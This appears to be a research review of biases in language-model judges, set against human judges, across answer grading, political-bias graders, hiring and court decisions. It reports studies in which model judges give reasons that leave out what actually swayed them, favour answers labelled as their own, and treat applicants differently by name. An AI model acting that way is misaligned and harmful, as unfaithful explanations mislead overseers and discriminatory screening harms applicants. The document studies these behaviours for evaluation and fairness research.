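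Some language-model judges now prefer longer answers, while others prefer shorter ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges, including Llama, preferred answers that the researchers had expanded, while Claude preferred the shorter originals and GPT-4o was almost neutral. In the October study, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five language models from 2026 penalized them. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, these five switched to the weaker one too often. Some of those switches may be reasonable, because the two answers were equally correct and differed only in clarity, which padding reduces.

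Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for every judge. That is surprisingly low, since the experts' choices on MT-Bench favoured longer answers and the judges mostly agreed with the experts. The result also comes from ordinary answers, whose length may reflect how much useful content they have, so it can't replace a test that uses padded answers.

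Fake references now make judges less likely to choose an answer, the opposite of the effect CALM was designed to catch. Among typed decision models, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the invented citation was on the weaker answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The 2026 language models were also less likely to choose the better answer when it had a fake citation. This could be good judgement, because the references were false and some were implausible. Only a test with real references could show whether the judges distrust citations in general.

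Emotional tone had the largest effect. When a rewrite made the better answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. However, a language model wrote these versions and may also have made them less clear.

Identity labels for an assistant, such as "refugee" or "Muslim", changed no more of the typed decision models' verdicts than the label "software engineer" did. Lukassen and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of fairness, because identity usually shows through names, dialect or topic rather than a label. The experiments on reward models tested dialect, which is a more realistic cue.

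### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A language model judge that picks its own answer may be right, because developers tend to choose strong models as judges, and strong models also write better answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's preference for its own answer could reflect quality, bias or both.

*InspectorRAGet* tried to separate the two by using human experts as the standard. GPT-4 matched the experts closely on most models' answers but seemed to favour its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead measures self-preference by subtracting a reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives itself 8 and the reference is 7, the self-preference is 1. The reference scores come from several strong language models, though, so any bias they share with the judge cancels out.

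A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly able model. If the rates were 40% and 36%, for example, only the difference of 4 percentage points would count as self-preference.

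*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) credits that study with tracing about 90% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. Its own experiment removed writing style from the comparison, so no judge could recognise its own prose. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing.

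Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than the others' sets. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, an advantage of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every set one of two neighbouring scores. Another analysis kept all ten judges and let the advantage vary between them. The average advantage was not significant, but it differed considerably from judge to judge. Some judges may therefore favour their own sets while others mark theirs down.

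In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the judge was told it was its own, whichever model had chosen it. All ten judges showed this difference. Most raised the scores of sets labeled as their own and lowered those of sets labeled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 only lowered scores and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

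The result partly held for research proposals. An "own" label raised a proposal's overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

Hiding the author's identity should prevent this kind of self-preference, and many evaluations already do this. It is harder when a program asks a model to criticise and revise its own draft, as in Constitutional AI, because the conversation shows who wrote the draft. Even when names are hidden, a judge may still recognise its own style, or just like it. The story experiment couldn't test for this because it left style out.

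Judges can also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that compare models from their own family with others. In these comparisons, a difference in quality can again look like favouritism. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* reports that judges treat answers differently, either more or less favourably, when the model that wrote them generates text by the same method as the judge.

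### Reasons that leave out the cause

Most model judges can explain their verdicts, which would make their biases easier to find if the explanations mentioned what changed the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether the explanations do so. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to questions on Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by humans, and to give a brief reason. They then added invented labels saying who wrote each text or when.

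When a label dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. Both judges also preferred texts labeled "human" to those labeled "language model". On the stories, swapping these labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. Several other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which is a few verdicts in a sample of 100.

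The judges' written reasons cited the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text and never mentioned a label. A date can be a fair reason to prefer an answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but none of the judges gave that reason.

This weakens the claim that a machine's explanations make its judgement transparent. None of the explanations in the study showed any sign that dates or authors mattered. Mullainathan's version of the claim is unaffected because it relies on experiments. Marioriyad and colleagues found the bias by giving the judge the same pair twice with the labels exchanged, which is harder with people because they may remember the first time. But someone who receives only a verdict and a reason can't run such an experiment to check whether the reason is the real one.

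Typed decision models give no reasons, but their probabilities can show a cue's influence even when the verdict stays the same. In four of the tests, including those for position and fake references, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts. Low probabilities also give some warning that a verdict is unreliable. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. In the tests of emotional tone and of references on the better answer, however, cues reversed even confident verdicts.

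### Biases that people share and biases that models add

A bias in a model judge is a reason not to replace people only if people have less of it or none. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. They also cite evidence that older model judges preferred long answers more than people did, which would mean those models amplified a human bias. The newest models dislike padding, which looks more like a reversal of that bias, but the October study had no human judges to compare them with.

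According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), an earlier study found that both people and language models trust the same text more when a label attributes it to a person rather than an AI. But models may be less susceptible than people to some labels. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about an argument's source biased people's judgements of logical fallacies more than those of language models.

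When texts aren't labelled by author, models tend to prefer those written by a model. For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected 109 product advertisements, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, all written by humans, and had language models write alternatives. They then showed a model one human and one model description of the same item and asked which product, paper or film it would recommend. They presented each pair in both orders. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

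| Item and writer of the model version | People chose the model version | Language models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People usually preferred the human-written advertisements, which suggests that the models didn't favor GPT-4's simply because they were better. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against human writers. The human baseline is weak because only 13 people took part, with six judging each type of item. Their tastes may not match the public's, although that alone can hardly explain a 53-point gap for products. There was no gap for film descriptions written by GPT-3.5.

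The preference is not mainly for the judge's own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 choices from the study, in which the same five models both wrote and judged the texts. The analysis separated how much all judges liked a writer's text, how much each judge liked model-written text in general, and any extra preference a judge had for its own text. That extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would probably have detected an effect of 5 points but could have missed one of 2 or 3. Every judge, whichever company made it, chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

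This shared taste is the clearest added bias in the studies of model judges described here. It could also harm people outside AI development. If shoppers rely on AI assistants, a seller who writes an advertisement without a model could lose sales to one who uses a model, even if human readers prefer the first seller's advertisement.

### Model graders of political bias

AI companies now use model judges to measure whether their own products are politically biased. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, such as asking for arguments for each American party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also checked whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model had refused to answer.

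Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Two competitors scored slightly higher than the Claude models, which is some evidence against strong self-preference in the grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different standard. About 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

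- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored up to 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI reports that bias was about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models, one of which was also the grader. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers that staff had written to illustrate the company's own rules for objectivity. This tests whether the grader follows OpenAI's standard, but not whether liberals and conservatives would accept that standard.

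In Anthropic's tests, its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models are more consistent than people.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Claude's even-handedness scores average about 90% across the six models. If two graders each approved 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, with both approving 81% and both rejecting 1%. On these assumptions, 92% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.56. Anthropic doesn't give the approval rates needed to correct the human figure in the same way.

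The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers when one only said the issue was complex, or when one side got a better argument. Claude rejected such pairs. Both graders used the same detailed rubric, but it left them room to decide what counts as biased, and they weighed substance and presentation differently.

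Graders can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose Claude and GPT-5 both find left-wing arguments slightly more convincing than equally good right-wing ones. They would both approve pairs in which the right-wing answer was a little stronger, and both object when the two answers were equally good. Their agreement would be high, and every score would contain the same error. The two companies' reports contain no evidence that their graders lean this way, but agreement between the graders couldn't reveal a shared bias.

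Other research gives reason to take this possibility seriously. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and model judges rate the same samples of models' behaviour. The model judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-reports, while people's ratings did not. Lukassen and colleagues also found that irrelevant cues reversed the verdicts of language models and typed decision models on largely the same prompts. How easily a prompt misled one kind of judge correlated at 0.95 with how easily it misled the other.

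A better test would have people from across the political spectrum grade the same pairs as the models, then compare the direction of their disagreements. Anthropic reports how often its human graders agreed with each other, but not how often the models agreed with them or what the graders' politics were. Even that test would require choosing a standard because, as Anthropic acknowledges, political bias has no agreed definition.

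## Hiring decisions by employers, trained classifiers and language models

Hiring offers an unusually clear standard for bias. People disagree about what a politically neutral answer looks like, but few would dispute that an employer should treat the same application the same way whatever name is on it. Economists were measuring employers against this standard long before anyone used a language model to read résumés.

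### Employers and matched applications

In a correspondence experiment, researchers apply for jobs as invented people, give each application a distinctively black or white name at random, and count the replies. The two groups of applications are equally good on average, so a consistent difference in replies must come from the names. The researchers don't need to know who would have done the job well, whereas the main obstacle in studying bail decisions is that nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

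For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés in response to newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Mullainathan later compared this experiment with the health program. The 50% advantage for white names was a difference of about 3.2 percentage points, because only about 6.5% of the applications with black names got a callback. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than those with black names.

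Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs with one black name and one white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names, so white names drew 9% more replies.

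The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

This is a baseline for employers, not strictly for people, because software may have done some of the screening. Outside platforms hosted the hiring websites of 83 of the 108 companies, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues calculate that the choice of platform explains only 0.1% of the variation in racial gaps between companies, but the standard deviations they report (about 0.6 points between platforms and 1.85 between companies) imply about 10%. Even at 10%, software probably didn't cause most of the differences between companies, though it could have affected all of them in the same way.

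The method also detects only reactions to the name. Finding disparate impact, such as the effect of a rule against gaps in employment history, requires data on real applicants.

### A classifier trained on employees' games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other companies. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics collects game results from at least 50 current employees in the same role, then trains a classifier to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The classifier scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

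The classifier isn't given names or résumés, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. But the model is trained to find people who play the games the way the client's current employees do. If the client's earlier hiring was biased, the model could reproduce some of that bias.

The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Bommasani and colleagues applied the test that American regulators use, the four-fifths rule:

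impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' recommendation rates counts as adverse impact if the difference is too large to be due to chance. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the system as a whole passes this test.

But pooling can hide failures. Suppose ten positions, each with its own model, get the same numbers of black and white applicants. Nine models recommend 58% of both groups, while the tenth recommends 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the black ones. The tenth position fails with a ratio of 0.70. Pooled across all ten positions, the rates are 56.4% for black applicants and 58.2% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.97, which passes.

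American guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers repeated the test for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them after a correction for the false positives expected from so many tests, and 17.6% did without it. The failing positions received about 26% of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact.

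Six in ten applicants didn't state their race, so the number of people affected is uncertain, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted it. They also had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. The gap in selection rates between groups is therefore enough to start an investigation under American law, but it doesn't prove that the models misjudged anyone. Making the rates equal could also conflict with other standards of fairness, as in the COMPAS dispute.

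The study also has no human baseline for adverse impact, because no recruiters assessed the same applicants. Kline and colleagues estimate that at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment discriminated against black names, but comparing this with the 10.6% for pymetrics does not show that pymetrics is more biased than employers. They counted jobs where a name changed the response to equivalent applications, while the pymetrics figure counts differences between real people who may also have played the games differently.

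### Rejection from every position

In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Pymetrics rejects 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all of them (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation with each position's own rejection rate, and the share of people rejected for every position was higher than expected for every number of applications.

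One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. If different models give high scores to similar ways of playing, a single poor session can lead to many rejections. The same model scores some applicants twice, because 42 models served more than one company.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in the data from Kline and colleagues, treating applications with the same first name and other key features as coming from one person. Complete rejection was about as common as it would be if the employers had decided independently. This is a weak human baseline because Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates, so part of the excess at pymetrics may not come from sharing an algorithm.

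Few people are likely to fail every pymetrics model. The company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But nobody applies for every job, and when the researchers limited each applicant to positions related to those they had actually chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

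Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this worry is exaggerated. Suppose two firms each have one vacancy and both use an algorithm that ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cal third. The first firm rejects Ben and hires Ann, so the second hires Ben. Cal is left without a job, but one person would also be left without a job if each firm had used its own ranking. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm can change who is unemployed but not how many people are.

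Their argument is about jobs, while the pymetrics figures measure recommendations. The cut-off of 0.5 doesn't fall when strong candidates take jobs elsewhere, so someone just below it may never reach a recruiter. Both claims can therefore be true, and a shared algorithm can still concentrate rejections on fewer people.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that employers sharing one algorithm could increase or reduce bias against groups, depending on the algorithms available. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would shut that group out, while a mixture might leave each group some jobs. If no algorithm were that extreme, sharing one couldn't exclude a whole group, but a mixture could by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find when there is only one algorithm to check.

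### Fourteen language models

Researchers can test language models the same way they test employers. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) collected about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively black or white. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone screen. They tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs each.

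This design is stricter than an experiment on employers. A recruiter who received two identical résumés under different names would notice, so Kline and colleagues had to vary other details and rely on averages. A language model doesn't remember the previous request, so it can judge the same profile under both names.

Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer say nothing about bias. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white name gets a yes, c the number in which only the black name does, and n the number of all pairs. Then

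gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If the names had no consistent effect, b and c would be about equal, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

By chance, this exceeds 3.84 only one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 186.

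Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names and four showed no significant gap. For seven of the nine, the gap remained significant after a correction for testing so many models. The table compares some of these models with the employers. A plus sign means white or male names did better, and an asterisk means the gap is not statistically significant. The callback rates for the models come from the race test.

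| | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, in Kline and colleagues | 24% | +2.1 | 0.0* |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

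Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo is more biased than employers, whose gap they put at 1.6 points. But the employer study's main estimate is 2.1 points, so the model's gap and the employers' are almost the same size.

The strength of the biases is harder to compare, because the callback rates are so different. Employers replied to white names 9% more often than to black names, while GPT-3.5-turbo approved white names only about 2% more often. But GPT-3.5-turbo rejected few people, and it rejected black names about 27% more often than white ones, compared with 3% for employers. The odds of a callback, which are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, account for both callbacks and rejections. White names had about 30% better odds with GPT-3.5-turbo and 12% better odds with employers, so by this measure the model amplified the human bias. With Llama-3.1-8B,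 black names had about 13% better odds, a bias about as strong as the employers' but in the opposite direction.

The other later models showed a smaller racial gap than employers did on either scale. Employers as a whole showed no gender gap, but 10 of the 12 later models tested for one significantly favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku approved women about a quarter more often than men.

A gap in favour of black or female names is still a bias, because identical applications should get identical answers. A white applicant who loses an interview because of a name has a valid complaint too. The reversed gap is hard to defend as compensation for discrimination by other employers, since the white applicants who lose out may not be the people who gained from that discrimination, and the size of the gap varies from model to model without anyone having chosen it.

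GPT-5.4-mini comes closest to passing on both race and gender. It still gave different answers within 1,775 of the race pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. It favored the white name in 871 of those pairs and the black name in 904, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Names may have influenced up to 7% of its decisions, but as noise rather than racial bias. Some of the differences may not come from the names, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at its most predictable setting.

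Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. That would fit the results, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare training methods. They also don't explain why GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same job postings and prompt.

### Beyond a one-word answer

Employers rarely screen applicants by deciding yes or no on each one separately. An employer with 500 applications and 20 interview slots would have little use for a model that approves 78% or 91% of applicants. That employer needs a ranking, in which a small preference could decide who gets the last few slots. The researchers also switched off GPT-5's step-by-step reasoning, which might reduce or increase its bias, and this experiment can't show which.

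Whether a model favours men or women can depend on what it is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average, although the same model had favoured women when deciding on callbacks.

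The two results may be compatible, because the male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic", to imitate how people tend to describe them. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. With the wording held fixed, GPT-4o-mini no longer valued men significantly higher. The other three models still did in the recruiter role, by 1.2% to 1.5%, but only Llama did in the expert role, by 2.0%.

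The male wording raised the salary estimate for every model in both roles. Some of the increase could be reasonable, because a phrase such as "business leader" may describe relevant experience. But if referees describe equally able men and women in different words, a model that gives higher estimates for the male words will turn the referees' bias into a difference in pay. No human recruiters estimated these salaries, so the study can't show whether people would have done the same.

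Earlier studies also disagree about race. One that Gao and colleagues cite, from 2023, found no detectable bias by race or gender, but used real résumés that differed in content as well. Keita and colleagues describe several more:

- In a 2024 study, language models writing hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and acceptance rates shifted with the wording of the prompt.
- In a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés, a GPT model gave women higher scores and black men lower ones.
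- Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic context defeated simple instructions to avoid bias. Interview rates then favoured black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

The last result gives the most reason to worry that the small gaps in the 14-model audit are misleading. Short, artificial profiles may make models look fairer than they would be in use.

### Résumés without names

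An employer could try to avoid these problems by deleting names from résumés. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how well this would hide an applicant's ethnic background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, with no names and English as the only language listed. The versions differed in a closing section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine language models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the hints were obvious, but their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the hints were subtle.

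The models showed little sign of using this information when they screened applicants. The common effect of a minority background was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point suitability scale. The yes-or-no shortlists also showed no serious gaps, but most models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for gaps to appear.

The form of the question mattered much more. In another test, Chen and Xiao had the models compare a résumé with the extra section to one without it. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly chose whichever résumé came first. In comparisons with Anglo applicants, forcing a choice produced a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94% of the time.

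The researchers conclude that the forced choice created the apparent discrimination, which is a good reason to distrust audits that don't allow ties. But an employer with one place left can't accept a tie either. If the employer makes the model break the tie, the model's arbitrary preferences will decide who gets the place, so drawing lots would be fairer.

### Interviews by AI

Some employers now use AI for interviews as well as résumés. In the largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruiting firm that was filling customer service jobs. These were entry-level posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants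 who were not offered a choice, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. Those hired were no less productive.

Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview transcripts and recordings, according to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*. The AI conducted interviews but did not judge the answers, so the experiment doesn't compare a machine overseer with a human one. It is better evidence about noise, because the AI covered the 14 required topics more consistently than human interviewers did. That consistency may have given the recruiters more useful information.

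A higher overall offer rate also doesn't measure differences between groups. The experiment's closest evidence on this is a survey in which applicants interviewed by the AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by people. The survey measured how applicants felt they had been treated, and some may have assumed that a machine wouldn't discriminate.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine assessments directly, which the pymetrics data do not allow. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States, and both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assessed the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the tool's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of applicants from underrepresented minorities, mainly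 black and Hispanic people, was over 7 points higher.

The shortlists may have differed because the recruiters marked women and minorities too low or because the tool marked them too high. Avery and colleagues therefore checked the applicants' careers a year later. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found work and how senior they were. If other employers discriminate against black applicants, as the correspondence experiments suggest, those applicants' careers would understate their ability. This would make a tool that favoured them look less accurate, so the tool's success is stronger evidence for it. Still, a score can predict well overall while being too generous to one group.

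The recruiters' scores also had faults unrelated to race or gender. They changed with the time of day, and a recruiter's opinion of the first answer affected the scores for later ones. Recruiters gave most candidates similar scores, which made it harder to pick out the best.

The interviews may undo some of the gain for women. Many were recorded, with applicants answering questions online and no interviewer present. Applicants invited to record an interview were 53% less likely to continue with their application than those who needed no interview, compared with 20% less likely for those invited to a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so a company that adopts both recorded interviews and the scoring tool could lose female applicants before the tool scores them.

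## Court cases and toxicity ratings judged by people and by models

An employer has no good reason to care about the name on a résumé, but it is less clear whether a judge should ignore a defendant's remorse, or how a moderator should decide that a comment is offensive. Researchers have had both language models and people judge court cases and rate comments for toxicity. In the court cases, much of the argument is about whether the human tendency that the models lack is a bias at all.

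### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether supplying such an army was enough for guilt, or whether the general must have "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Each judge had about an hour to read the facts, the briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and then affirm or reverse the conviction.

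The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports affirming the conviction. The others received a ruling that it is necessary, which supports reversing. Neither ruling was binding, so a judge could disagree with it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

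A follow-up, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), put the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then gave GPT-4o each of the case's four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
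|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Across both precedents, judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic defendant's. GPT-4o upheld 84% and 90% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance, and the students did not distinguish between the two defendants. GPT-4o and the students followed precedent more than the judges did. When precedent supported reversal, the share of convictions upheld fell from 98% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 92% to 60% for the students. The judges' share rose, though not significantly.

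Nearly all of the judges' sympathy effect comes from the first row. The percentages imply that only ten judges saw that version, and that six of them reversed. When the precedent supported reversal, judges treated the two defendants almost alike. The overall effect is statistically significant, but it would be much smaller if two or three judges had decided differently. It may also partly reflect judges' reactions to nationality, because the remorseful defendant was always a Croat and the unrepentant one always a Serb.

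None of the three groups mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its opinions and the judges in 61% of theirs, although precedent had no detectable effect on how the judges decided. The model judges that preferred texts with recent dates also left the dates out of their reasons, so people and models share this fault. Three judges wrote reasons for affirming but entered votes to reverse, which Spamann and Klöhn later corrected in the data. GPT-4o made no such errors, but when Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of its decisions changed.

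### Attempts to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o respond more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so both factors had little effect on its prediction.

The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. GPT-4o often mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work, but only to dismiss it as no excuse for what he had done, and it still showed no significant sympathy effect. The instruction did remove the effect of precedent, which brought GPT-4o's decisions slightly nearer to the judges', but not by making it respond to sympathy as they do.

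The researchers gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges consider whether trapped cavers committed murder when they killed and ate a companion. The model predicted that two of the five would affirm Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when the researchers told it to adopt each of the five philosophies itself, it affirmed the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", who should be willing to depart from a rule that works badly, it used policy arguments to defend the rule.

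Posner and Saran found a sympathy effect with only one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had been right. GPT-4o agreed with the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than with the unsympathetic defendant's. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges' behaviour, but the judges had upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

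They also repeated the original experiment 14 times with other models and randomness settings, and in 12 of these the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But Gemini 3 Pro's affirmance rates still differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, and from the judges' by almost 60. Following the precedent every time would produce roughly these gaps, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been more rigid than the students.

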